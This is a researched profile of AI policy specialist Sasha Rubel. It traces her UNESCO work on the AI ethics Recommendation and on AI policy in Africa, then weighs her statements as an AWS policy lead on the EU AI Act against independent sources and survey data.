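# Sasha Rubel on AI ethics and regulation, from UNESCO to Amazon Web Services

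## Who is Sasha Rubel, and what was her part in UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics?

Sasha Rubel is a Franco-American policy specialist who leads public policy on artificial intelligence for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Before that she spent about twelve years at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, where she coordinated work on AI from 2018 until October 2021. In those years UNESCO's member states negotiated the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding global standard that they adopted in November 2021. Rubel often speaks as someone who has worked both for an organisation that writes norms for AI and for a company that has to work under them. How far her time at UNESCO supports the first part of that claim depends on who did what there between 2019 and 2021.

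### From anthropology to AI policy

Rubel trained as an anthropologist. According to her Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) profile, *Sasha Rubel*, she studied at the École normale supérieure, took a master's degree combining anthropology and new media, and "has undertaken" a PhD on new technologies from an anthropological perspective. She also trained as a dancer and video artist.

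The fullest account of her UNESCO years comes from WIL Europe, a leadership network for women. After several years in West Africa, she joined UNESCO's Culture Sector in 2009 to bring digital tools into programmes that preserve cultural heritage. In 2011 she moved to the executive office of the Communication and Information Sector, which is responsible for internet policy, access to information and digital transformation. She was posted to Addis Ababa in 2013 and Dakar in 2015, then returned to Paris in spring 2018 to coordinate work on digital transformation, internet governance and AI. *Sasha Rubel*, a speaker page from Brazil's internet registry, NIC.br, gives her title there as programme specialist, a professional post some way below the assistant directors-general who run UNESCO's sectors.

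More recent biographies give her a larger role. IAPP's *Sasha Rubel*, a page from an association of privacy professionals, describes her as having led UNESCO's work on AI and digital innovation for more than twelve years. Twelve years is the length of her whole time at UNESCO, including her heritage work and African postings; she coordinated AI work for about three and a half. The description of her doctorate has changed too. In May 2026 she told Deslandes (2026), in *From UNESCO to AWS*, that her PhD work focused on responsible AI in indigenous communities, a narrower and more current subject than the one on the OECD page. Both newer accounts could be true, since "digital innovation" is a broad term and a thesis can have several themes. But both describe earlier work in the terms of her present job, and her account of her part in the Recommendation may do the same.

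### Her advisory roles

Her biographies usually add three advisory roles, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* lists Rubel as a member of the council, which gives the Irish government independent advice on AI policy. The government set it up in January 2024 for an initial two years. Members are unpaid and serve as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, according to the department's announcement of the first meeting, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government*. Rubel therefore does not represent AWS on the council, although her official entry introduces her by her AWS job. A lawyer from OpenAI sat on the council on the same terms.

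It is less clear whether Rubel is still a member. She was one in late 2025, when Linehan interviewed her at an AWS conference for *Europe's AI problem isn't technology but policy*. In August 2026 the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) called two of her colleagues "former members" of the council. They may have stepped down to join that board, which oversees Ireland's new AI Office, or the council's term may have ended. AIDAQ's *Sasha Rubel*, a conference biography online in September 2026, still described her role in the present tense.

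Rubel's biographies and the Irish government describe her as a "member" of the OECD's Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), which advises on how to put the OECD's AI principles into practice. The OECD page lists her under business as a "ONE AI Observer". Since the network belongs to the OECD, "observer" is the safer word.

The third role has the weakest evidence. Several biographies call her a "founding member" of the Global Partnership on AI. The OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* notes that France and Canada led this initiative and that it joined forces with the OECD in mid-2024. The partnership's members are countries, so no individual could formally have been a founding member. She may have taken part in its early expert work or represented UNESCO there, but the claim rests on her own biographies.

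### What a UNESCO recommendation asks of states

UNESCO's two main kinds of legal instrument are conventions, which are treaties that bind the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which need no ratification and whose norms are not binding. *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, an early UNESCO working document, describes a recommendation as a way to influence national laws and practices by inviting governments to apply its norms and report periodically on what they have done.

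The adopted text keeps to that model. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) asks member states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever legislative or other measures their constitutions require. A government that does nothing faces no court or penalty. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, described the arrangement more hopefully when the text was adopted. Global Issues' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) quotes her as saying that it gives states the responsibility to apply it at their level, with regular reports to UNESCO.

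In November 2020, Rubel chaired a session at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy. One speaker was Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation, which was then working towards an AI treaty. He said that governments can be held to account under a binding text because they have taken on an obligation, not just made a commitment. The session's transcript is titled *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020).

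### Two years of drafting

In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, asked for the Recommendation to be written within two years. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, chosen for geographical balance, who wrote a first draft over six weeks that spring. A public consultation followed from June to August. Dafna Feinholz, of UNESCO's bioethics and ethics of science section, told the Internet Governance Forum session that the online part had drawn more than 50,000 comments, in addition to regional consultations and workshops with Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal.

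The experts revised their text, and UNESCO sent it to governments in September 2020. Forty-eight member states and two observers sent comments, and UNESCO's secretariat spent January and February 2021 incorporating them. Government-appointed experts then negotiated online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) lists about three hundred participants from 102 member states. The United States, which was not a UNESCO member at the time, attended as an observer.

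The first session, in April, got through only a small part of the text, so the chairperson scheduled three weeks of extra consultations before June, in which delegates worked through more than 300 amendments in over 40 hours. Golestan Radwan (the transcript calls her Sally), an adviser to Egypt's minister for AI and one of the 24 experts, had foreseen the difficulty. She told Rubel's 2020 session that a global text has to be general enough for everyone to accept and specific enough to be useful, and that these two requirements are mutually exclusive.

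Several disputes in the UNESCO rapporteur's report bear her out, though the text did not always give way:

- Some states wanted to recognise only those rights that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already lists. Privacy stayed in as a right. Access to information, and being told when an algorithm processes one's data, lost that status.
- Iran and Russia tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, and failed.
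- Most states wanted to keep a provision that AI systems should not have legal personality. Japan agreed to it but asked that the door stay open for later discussion.
- Singapore objected that a call to share code or datasets, where serious harm to human rights is foreseeable, did not specify who should receive them. It feared for privacy, trade secrets and cybersecurity. The sentence survived.
- Russia argued that evaluating states was no business of UNESCO's. The others kept the evaluation tools, but one key paragraph now offers them to "interested Member States".

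The General Conference adopted the result by acclamation on 23 November 2021.

### Values, principles and two prohibitions

The Recommendation has three layers, from the abstract to the practical. The first consists of four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Feinholz said in 2020 that the drafters had deliberately made the environment a value because other AI guidelines neglected it. The value of peaceful and interconnected societies draws on ubuntu, the African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. When Britain asked during the negotiations where the paragraph on this value came from, the rapporteur cited three African scholars.

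The Recommendation follows its values with ten principles, most of them familiar from other guidelines: proportionality, safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency, accountability, public literacy, and governance that involves many stakeholders. The principle of proportionality means that an AI system should go no further than a legitimate aim requires. It also sets the plainest limits in the document. States and companies should not use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their conduct or personal traits and treating them accordingly. The Recommendation has no penalties, so a government that runs a social scoring system risks only its reputation under it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, bans certain kinds of social scoring and enforces the ban with fines.

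The eleven policy areas take up most of the text and distinguish it from the many earlier lists of principles. They set out what governments should do about data, gender, culture, education, labour, health and more. The first is ethical impact assessment, a procedure for working out how an AI system will affect people's rights, the environment and vulnerable groups. *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Kaushik, 2021), published within weeks of adoption, summarises the provisions.

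### How far states have applied it

Most of the visible follow-up to the Recommendation consists of assessments. UNESCO built the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a structured review of whether a country has the laws, institutions and skills to govern AI. More than 80 countries had used it by February 2026, according to a UNESCO speaker whose remarks appear in Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action* (2026). UNDP published Bangladesh's report, *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), in November 2025, and India's came out a few months later at the AI summit in New Delhi.

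That is wide take-up for a voluntary tool, but the number counts governments that have reviewed their readiness, which is far short of changing a law. The reviews are also not independent audits. UNESCO prepared India's with the government's own IndiaAI Mission, as CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026) reports, and El Salvador's with the country's national AI agency. The El Salvador review found that the country has strong legal structures and is a regional leader in AI readiness, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. A state that wants to hide its surveillance practices can decline to take part.

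In September 2026, nearly five years after the Recommendation was adopted, UNESCO held its fourth global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh. The theme was still how to turn principles into practice. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) quotes UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, saying that "governance struggles to keep pace" with the technology.

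### What Rubel did, and what she did not

Rubel argued publicly for a UNESCO instrument before UNESCO had a mandate to write one. On 10 April 2019 she chaired a dialogue on AI ethics in Geneva, at the annual follow-up forum to the World Summit on the Information Society. She introduced herself as the coordinator of UNESCO's work on the summit and on the ethical dimensions of AI. She told the audience that no global ethical framework for AI existed and that UNESCO had a responsibility to lead the debate. The transcript, the WSIS Forum's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also includes remarks from her panel that qualify this claim. Amandeep Singh Gill, who ran the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, counted more than a hundred initiatives on AI principles and worried about the proliferation. Karine Perset of the OECD expected her organisation to adopt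 its principles the following month. Rubel's claim holds if "global" means open to nearly every state, which the OECD is not.

The intellectual groundwork came from elsewhere. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher on UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, presented the commission's preliminary study, which UNESCO's Executive Board was discussing that same month. (Verbeek's example of bias from training data was a recruitment algorithm at Amazon, whose cloud business Rubel joined two and a half years later.)

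The draft existed by November 2020, and the Internet Governance Forum transcript shows the division of labour. Rubel opened the session, explained that it would look at how to turn principles into policy, and left Feinholz to present the mandate and the draft's values, principles and policy areas. Rubel then thanked "you and your team" for their cooperation and named two of the team's members, which suggests that she worked in a different department.

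The 24 experts wrote the text, and UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) credits the head of the Social and Human Sciences Sector and Feinholz's section within it with supporting them. Rubel worked in a different sector, Communication and Information.

Remarks by Rubel's guests in 2020, however, are some evidence that she helped to bring outside organisations into the consultation and worked on the practical tools meant to accompany the Recommendation. Sophie Peresson of the International Chamber of Commerce thanked "Sasha, Dafna, and the others" for including business in an exercise that she said covered both drafting the Recommendation and capacity building, which means helping institutions acquire the skills and tools to make policy. Perset congratulated Feinholz and Rubel on their work and singled out the guidance on implementation.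 These remarks only suggest what Rubel did, since both speakers were partners at a public event and had reason to be gracious.

The Recommendation also reflects the work of her sector. One of its eleven policy areas is communication and information, and the preamble cites the internet principles that Rubel had promoted in Geneva. Iran asked to delete a reference to the indicators built on those principles, but the other states refused. Nothing links Rubel personally to these passages, but UNESCO's papers tend to credit offices rather than individual staff, so she may have commented on the wording without being named.

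In the 2026 interview with Deslandes, Rubel said that at the UN she had "led initiatives on responsible AI, including developing recommendations on AI ethics". The plural "recommendations" could accurately describe other advice she gave governments over the years, but under a headline about her path from UNESCO to AWS, most readers will take it to mean the Recommendation and assume she was its lead author. The evidence supports a smaller role. She argued for a global standard and convened the people with a stake in it, while colleagues in another sector ran the drafting and presented the text. She left UNESCO in October 2021, a month before the vote, so others carried out the readiness assessments that followed.

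## How did she approach AI policy in Africa and the Global South?

In her African postings, Rubel was UNESCO's liaison officer to the African Union and an adviser in the Sahel, according to her OECD profile. The framework she later used for AI was a set of four principles that UNESCO's member states had adopted in 2015 for the internet in general, not specifically for Africa. The principles, known as ROAM, are human rights, openness, accessibility and multi-stakeholder participation, which means that governments, companies, researchers and civil society make the rules together. UNESCO later turned the principles into 303 indicators for reviewing a country and added an X to the name for issues that cut across all four, such as gender. In her opening remarks at the 2020 Internet Governance Forum session, Rubel said the framework was guiding UNESCO's work on AI.

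### ROAM-X, applied to AI

UNESCO's book-length report *Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies* (2019) applies the framework to AI letter by letter and adds chapters on gender and Africa. Its named authors are Xianhong Hu, Bhanu Neupane and colleagues, not Rubel. The report came out of her sector, whose head, Moez Chakchouk, wrote the foreword. Media Rights Agenda reported that UNESCO launched it in Berlin on 27 November 2019.

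A short preview of the UNESCO report shows how the letters work, using the example of software that removes hateful or violent posts from social media.

| Letter | Question for a policy | Automated removal of posts |
|---|---|---|
| R, rights | Does it respect free expression, privacy and equality? | The software takes down incitement to hatred, but it also blocks legitimate posts, and their authors have few ways to appeal. |
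| O, openness | Can outsiders examine the technology, use the data and enter the market? | Some systems are too complex for anyone to explain a single removal, even if the company discloses its rules. Auditors can still check the results. |
| A, accessibility | Do people have the connections, skills and data to use AI and build it? | Large platforms own the user data that trains such software, so a newcomer would struggle to build a better version. |
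| M, multi-stakeholder | Do the people affected help to make the rules? | The platform should consult outsiders on its terms of service. |
| X, cross-cutting | Do women, or people in Africa, fare worse? | Biased training data can lead to unfair removals, and the software may work badly in smaller African languages. |

UNESCO discusses automated removal only under rights; the other rows apply its more general points to the same case.

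The ROAM principles give a regulator a thorough list of questions but no rule for what to do when two principles conflict. In the preview's example, open data helps small developers train their own systems, which serves openness and access, but anyone who combines several open data sets may be able to identify the people in them, which infringes their privacy. A government could therefore cite ROAM to justify either publishing its health data or withholding it.

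UNESCO was concerned that speakers of smaller African languages could miss out on AI translation and speech-to-text. It also worried that African data could be mined without benefiting local people, or traded abroad with too little regard for privacy. Many African governments had no AI policy to address these risks.

UNESCO has also used the indicators to review individual countries. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa* (Sibal and Neupane, 2021) summarises the results for three of them. In Benin, the reviewers recommended creating a national observatory for the internet and AI and revising the country's Digital Code to cover AI. In Senegal, they recommended effective protection of online privacy and more staff and equipment for the existing observatory. In Kenya, which already had a robust internet environment, they recommended enforcing the laws and evaluating them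 regularly. These recommendations are sensible, but they are not evidence that the governments acted on them. UNESCO was still promoting ROAM-X at the Internet Governance Forum in 2025.

### What African governments said they needed

Sibal and Neupane wrote their publication mainly to find out what African governments lacked. The UN Secretary-General had complained that digital capacity building was "supply-driven as opposed to needs-based", and UNESCO wanted to start from the needs. Sibal and Neupane thank Rubel and about twenty other people for feedback on the survey and the report.

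On 5 March 2020, UNESCO published a 34-question survey online in English and French and sent it to its national commissions, the bodies that link each government to the organisation. It extended the deadline from early April to the end of June because of the pandemic, and its field offices followed up to get replies. Of 121 responses, 48 were complete, and these came from 32 of Africa's 54 countries. When a country sent several, the analysis used the one from the ministry responsible for digital technology, or from the only government body that had replied.

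The answers describe governments with very little preparation for AI:

- 26 countries reported significant staff gaps in dealing with the ethics of AI, and six said that they had the capacity.
- 19 had neither legal frameworks for AI nor enough staff to deal with its legal implications.
- 29 asked for training for members of parliament and parliamentary staff. Only Equatorial Guinea said that its parliament had already taken steps of its own.
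- 29 asked for training for the judiciary, and two said that their judges had made a start.

It matters who answered for the six confident countries. The ministry for telecommunications and digital development answered for Madagascar, and the communications ministry for the Republic of the Congo. But the education ministry answered for Angola, a council of computer professionals for Sudan, and the ministry for culture, tourism and the arts for Equatorial Guinea. Togo sent two replies, one from a university and one from its national commission for UNESCO. Egypt had a National AI Council led by a minister and still reported a significant gap. Perhaps officials who have tried to make AI policy are more aware of what they lack. If so, some of the six may have been less prepared than the 26.

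Even the factual answers need to be read carefully. Sibal and Neupane count Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe among 13 countries that had launched AI strategies, but note elsewhere that these three had described their strategies as still under way.

The survey report acknowledges that respondents differed in how much they knew and that 32 countries do not give a complete picture of the continent. UNESCO was also asking governments whether they wanted its own help, and all 32 said yes to help with building capacity, an answer that required nothing of them. The survey is therefore good evidence of what governments wanted but weak evidence of how competent they were. The wish for parliamentary training is the most believable result because there was almost no existing effort to provide it.

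Respondents also ranked their priorities, at a time when UNESCO was drafting an ethics text. Twenty-seven countries called the ethics of AI important, but only 12 called it urgent, while 22 called using AI for economic growth urgent.

### One per cent of Finland, one per cent of Egypt

Golestan Radwan, the Egyptian ministerial adviser who spoke at Rubel's 2020 session, explained why capacity building is harder than just providing training. She imagined a global target of teaching 1% of the population about AI. In Finland, with 5.5 million people and full literacy, that means about 50,000 people. In Egypt, with 100 million people and an official literacy rate of 70%, it means a million. Many of them would first have to learn to read and write, then to use digital tools, before they could learn about AI. The money might have to come out of basic education, which she described as "a tough call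 to make" even before considering AI ethics.

Her target had a precedent in Finland, which was aiming to have 1% of its people take *Elements of AI*, a University of Helsinki course. Sibal and Neupane cite this as an example of how countries were teaching citizens about AI.

Egypt could get around part of Radwan's difficulty by training graduates in Cairo, since far more than a million Egyptians can read. The official figures would then show that it had met the target, but the people who most need help would get none. Her objection is therefore best understood as one about the measure, because a percentage doesn't show who received the training or what the country gave up to pay for it.

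Rubel was moderating, with several speakers still to come, and she replied briefly. The live captions garble part of her reply, but the main points are clear. She thanked Radwan for her concrete recommendations and highlighted the need for national legal frameworks, ethical AI that does not stifle entrepreneurship, and a bottom-up approach in which practice drives principles. She did not address literacy or budgets. Radwan had mentioned entrepreneurship only in passing, as the concern of "capitalist-minded countries", which she contrasted with countries that put more weight on safety nets for workers.

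Elsewhere in the session, Rubel said she wanted capacity building to go in both directions, with judges learning about digital technology and engineers learning about ethics. She also wanted women, indigenous communities, minorities and disabled people to help develop AI. UNESCO and its partners had already been training judges and other court professionals in Latin America and Africa since 2014, mostly through online courses on free expression, and were preparing a course on AI. Online courses suit judges with a good internet connection, but they don't help a ministry that must choose between AI courses and primary schools.

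Radwan proposed assessing each country separately, which UNESCO later did with its readiness reviews, and letting regions agree on a position first. An African Union working group had already tried the regional approach informally during the drafting of the Recommendation. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024.

### "Missing Links in AI Governance"

Rubel was also one of six credited editors of *Missing Links in AI Governance* (Prud'homme, Régis et al., 2023), a book about the people and subjects that AI policy overlooks. UNESCO and Mila issued a worldwide call for contributions in 2021 and published 18 of them two years later. The French edition, *Angles morts de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2023), lists her as "Sasha Rubel (2021)", presumably because her work on it ended when she left UNESCO. Its title page names only three editors, including Benjamin Prud'homme,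 who had spoken on her 2020 panel.

The editors wanted to shift the discussion from what specialists already understand to their blind spots. Some chapters cover indigenous peoples' rights and LGBTI people. Marie-Therese Png of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote about the paradoxes of participation for the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

There are two explanations for why these countries have so little say, and they call for different remedies. In his foreword, Tawfik Jelassi, the head of Rubel's former sector, points to gaps in human and institutional capacity, much as the survey did. The natural response to those gaps is training and advice. In a separate paper, *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) pays more attention to power. She contrasts the "inclusive" AI governance promoted by institutions in rich countries with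 the work of scholars and practitioners aligned with the Global South, and her concerns include monopolies over infrastructure and regulation. If she is right, even a well-trained ministry may have to accept terms set by those who own the computers and write the rules.

The book includes this view. One chapter, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew Ng, is titled "Big AI can centralize decision-making and power, and that's a problem", according to AIhub's *Missing links in AI governance* (2023). But the book's publishers are in Paris and Montreal and the Quebec government helped fund it, so Png's criticism of inclusion led from the North applies to some extent to the book. It is unclear which explanation Rubel prefers, since an editor does not have to agree with every chapter. Her public remarks at UNESCO were mostly about capacity and cooperation.

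### Africa since she joined AWS

Her current employer, AWS, sells the kind of infrastructure that Png is worried about. Jyoti Ball, who runs AWS in sub-Saharan Africa, set out the company's plans at a summit in Johannesburg in 2026 (Malinga, 2026, *AWS puts $2.3bn behind Africa's cloud, AI future*). AWS says it has invested over $819 million in African infrastructure since 2018 and will add $1.5 billion by 2029. It also says over one million Africans have had training in cloud and AI skills.

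By Radwan's arithmetic, a million people is 1% of Egypt's population, but less than a tenth of 1% of Africa's, which is about 1.5 billion. The one million figure also does not distinguish between people who trained for a year and people who watched an introductory video.

Ball argued that AI lets Africa skip stages of development that richer countries went through, as several African countries did when they adopted mobile phones without building many landlines. But AI requires more infrastructure than mobile phones do. Global Voices' *Why do less than 12 percent of Africans have AI access?* (2026) points out that governments are announcing AI strategies while millions of households still lack reliable electricity.

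Remarks by Rubel about Africa since she joined AWS are hard to find, although her job covers the continent. In her May 2026 interview with Deslandes, she recalled that much of her UN work had been in sub-Saharan Africa, on how to combine responsible AI with social impact. She said she wanted to put AI into the hands of the people "closest to real-world problems". Her example was her 96-year-old father, who used a chatbot to access his social security benefits when he could not have managed a traditional website. This was a real gain in access, but he already had an internet connection, a benefits system to claim from and a language the chatbot could handle.

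## What does she say about the EU AI Act, and do her figures support it?

Since joining AWS, Rubel has spoken mostly about Europe, and above all about the EU AI Act. She supports the Act's basic approach of regulating each use of AI according to its risk, but objects that companies struggle to work out what it requires and that it overlaps with other EU laws. Independent evidence supports much of that complaint, but her statistics support it less well because most are executives' opinions and estimates from a survey that AWS pays for.

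### What the Act requires, and when

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* explains with examples. The start dates in this table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Level of risk | Examples | What the Act does | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Bans the practice | February 2025; December 2026 for AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
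| High, because of the use | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding on loans | Requires risk management, documentation, good data and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High, as part of a regulated product | AI in robot-assisted surgery | Requires the same | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited | Chatbots | Requires the company to tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Adds no duties | None |

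Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. As of early December 2026, most of the Act applies, but the duties for high-risk systems do not.

Those duties would have begun in August 2026 for uses such as CV sorting. In November 2025 the Commission suggested changes in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Talks between the Parliament and the member states overran because the two sides disagreed about products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They signed the resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, and postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 months for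 regulated products.

The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Software Improvement Group, a consultancy, notes that negotiators dropped a plan to make the new dates conditional. The dates now hold even if the remaining standards are late.

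The Omnibus also simplified some things. It eased the obligations of smaller organisations, as the public policy professor Philip Haynes explains in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, and put AI in machinery under machinery law to avoid overlapping rules. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo shares the industry's view that the Act overregulates, and thinks the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. For most companies with a high-risk system, the biggest change is the date.

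### What Rubel has asked for

In May 2024, a week after EU governments gave the Act their final approval, Rubel appeared before the Irish parliament's enterprise committee alongside Google and Microsoft. She said that the regulatory environment has to provide certainty, according to RTÉ's *Tech companies call for introduction of AI regulations*. (The headline fits Microsoft better than her. Its representative was the one who asked legislators to set "guard rails".)

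In their joint opening statement, she and Ed Brophy, Amazon's head of public policy in Ireland, said AI could add €600 billion to Europe's economic output. They said governments that did not tackle regulation, digital skills and access to technology would risk losing their share, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom will create unprecedented opportunities, Oireachtas committee to hear*. The €600 billion figure came from an early edition of the AWS survey. *AWS AI Europe*, a repost of the company's text, shows that the figure depended on adoption continuing to grow by 32% a year. A third of businesses already used AI, so at that rate every business in Europe would have been using it within about four years, and the growth could not have lasted until 2030.

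By December 2025 Rubel wanted more than certainty, and in ITPro's *Responsibility and innovation are not opposites* she also called for Europe to simplify its rules and align them internationally. She said customers ask her every day how the Act fits with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and with the Copyright Directive. In AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (April 2026), she criticised rules that depend on a company's size, saying they discourage firms from growing. That puts her somewhat at odds with the Omnibus, which gives smaller organisations lighter duties.

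In October 2026 she asked for "one coherent framework, common definitions, and a clear point of contact". She told Robinson (2026), in *Q&A*, that the Commission's simplification proposals were a step in the right direction. The Omnibus on AI had been law for two months by then, so she may have meant the wider package of digital reforms that included it.

Certainty and simplification can conflict. The European Parliament (2026) approved a 16-month delay less than seven weeks before the August 2026 deadline. A company that had prepared for that deadline may now find its duties easier to meet, but it has also learned that EU deadlines can move, and a competitor that did not prepare has saved money.

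Rubel also says that a founder can face different rules, interpretations and regulators in 27 countries. The Act is an EU regulation, so the same text applies directly in every member state. Her point is stronger about regulators, because each country decides which bodies enforce the Act. Ireland has given nine bodies a role in protecting fundamental rights alone.

International alignment is harder still where governments want control over their data. Rubel told Linehan in late 2025 that sovereignty "is about giving customers that control while still allowing them to scale", meaning control over who has access to data and where it is stored. AWS is investing €7.8 billion in a European Sovereign Cloud with European staff. But the US Cloud Act can force American companies to hand over data wherever they keep it, according to ITPro's *AWS says only Europeans will run its European Sovereign Cloud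 service*. A French hospital that chooses an AWS data centre in Europe is therefore still using a company subject to US courts. A Microsoft executive admitted to the French Senate in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without France's permission.

### A diagnostic tool under three laws

Rubel's most concrete example of overlap is an AI tool that helps doctors make a diagnosis. Suppose a company has built a program to mark possible tumours on lung scans. Medical device law requires the program to have a CE mark, which means the company must show that it is safe and works as intended. The GDPR requires the company to have a lawful basis for using patients' scans. The AI Act will require the company to manage risks, document the system, check the quality of its training data and make sure a person can oversee the results. "Each has its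 own authority, compliance obligations and enforcement path," Rubel told Robinson.

Some of this work is not duplication. Only the GDPR deals with whether a hospital had the right to share the scans that trained a program, and a program can be excellent at finding tumours even if the hospital had no such right. The overlap is between medical device law and the AI Act, which both require risk management and technical documentation. The 2024 text allows for this by making the AI requirements part of the assessment that the device already has to pass and letting the company keep a single set of technical documents. That should spare the company a second approval, though its staff still have to learn two sets of rules.

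Her statement that the tool faces these regimes "all at the same time" is also premature, because the Act's high-risk duties for medical devices start in August 2028. The company does have to spend money preparing for them. Nobody yet knows how well the combined assessment will work.

Others without AWS's commercial interest have reached similar conclusions about overlap. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues for more precise rules and clearer responsibilities, which it distinguishes from deregulation. A policy brief of the same name (2025) lists conflicting definitions and redundant documentation among the obstacles. The EU accepted the argument about overlap in the case of machinery.

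Rubel goes further and says that healthcare organisations are spending money on reconciling rules instead of on life-saving innovation. Her evidence is that more than half of them report a significant rise in compliance spending. That figure doesn't show what the spending achieved, and some of it presumably made patients safer. In the same survey, healthcare organisations adopt AI less often than other businesses (41% against 54%) but lead on governance, which Rubel praised as a "disciplined approach". Strict regulation may be one reason for that discipline.

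### Red flags and "missed use"

In the December 2025 interview with ITPro, Rubel compared overregulating AI to Britain's "red flag" law, the Locomotive Act of 1865. The act limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom walked ahead with a red flag. She said the law badly damaged the car industry in its infancy.

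Parliament wrote the law for steam traction engines, heavy machines that frightened horses and damaged roads. An 1878 act dropped the general requirement for a flag, although someone still had to walk in front. Carl Benz patented his petrol car eight years later, in 1886. In 1896 Parliament removed the walking requirement for light vehicles and raised their speed limit. British carmaking did start later than French and German carmaking, and the law is a plausible part of the explanation.

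The history therefore supports a warning that rules made for one machine can hold back the next, but it is a poor comparison for the AI Act, which leaves most AI systems unregulated. The 1896 reform, which set lighter rules for lighter vehicles, was closer to the Act's approach than the 1865 law was. Rubel criticised regulation that tries to prevent "every single possible misuse", which the Act does not attempt.

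She concluded more broadly from the comparison that governments should worry about "missed use" as well as misuse. This is a fair point, because if a good diagnostic tool reaches hospitals two years late, some patients will die of tumours it would have found. But counting both kinds of loss does not settle how to weigh them, especially when they fall on different people. For example, software that sorts CVs quickly benefits the employer but harms any applicant it wrongly rejects.

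The two terms also leave out the problem that the high-risk rules mainly address, which is AI that fails in normal use. An employer who uses recruitment software as its maker intended is not misusing it, but the software may still mark down qualified women. The Act's duties on data and oversight are largely about such failures.

### The survey behind her figures

Most of Rubel's numbers come from *Unlocking Europe's AI Potential*, an AWS survey that the consultancy Strand Partners carries out each year. AI Magazine describes it as one of two flagship projects that Rubel leads at AWS, so she is promoting her own project when she quotes it. The 2026 edition covers 17,000 businesses and 17,000 citizens in 17 European countries.

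For an earlier edition of the survey, Strand Partners questioned about 1,000 members of the public and 1,000 founders, chief executives or other top managers in each country, according to its *Detailed methodology*. It found them through online panels and weighted the answers to correct imbalances in the sample. That edition included Britain, Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU.

These are large samples, so chance errors should be small. The greater difficulties are what the questions measure and how people repeat the answers.

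Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake* reported in 2025 that 68% of businesses "struggle to understand" their responsibilities under the EU AI Act. Rubel's interview with Linehan gives the figure as 68% who "don't understand" them. This is a stronger claim, because a business can struggle to understand its responsibilities and still come to understand them.

Other surveys give different results. The law firm Arthur Cox found that only 25% of Irish companies were unclear about their obligations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms 'unclear on AI obligations'* (2025). It surveyed people responsible for decisions about AI, including lawyers and compliance staff, who ought to know more than the average chief executive. Another Irish law firm, William Fry (2026), asked a broader question and found that 55% of businesses did not understand what was changing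 in the rules on technology, data and AI. Law firms also have an interest in these results, because they sell advice on regulation. Confusion is clearly common, but estimates range from a quarter of companies to more than half.

Rubel says that many organisations spend up to 40% of their IT budgets on compliance. Her "up to" makes the claim more cautious than Amazon's, which gave 40% as the overall share. Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI but startups signal early warning* reports a share of 42% in the 2026 edition.

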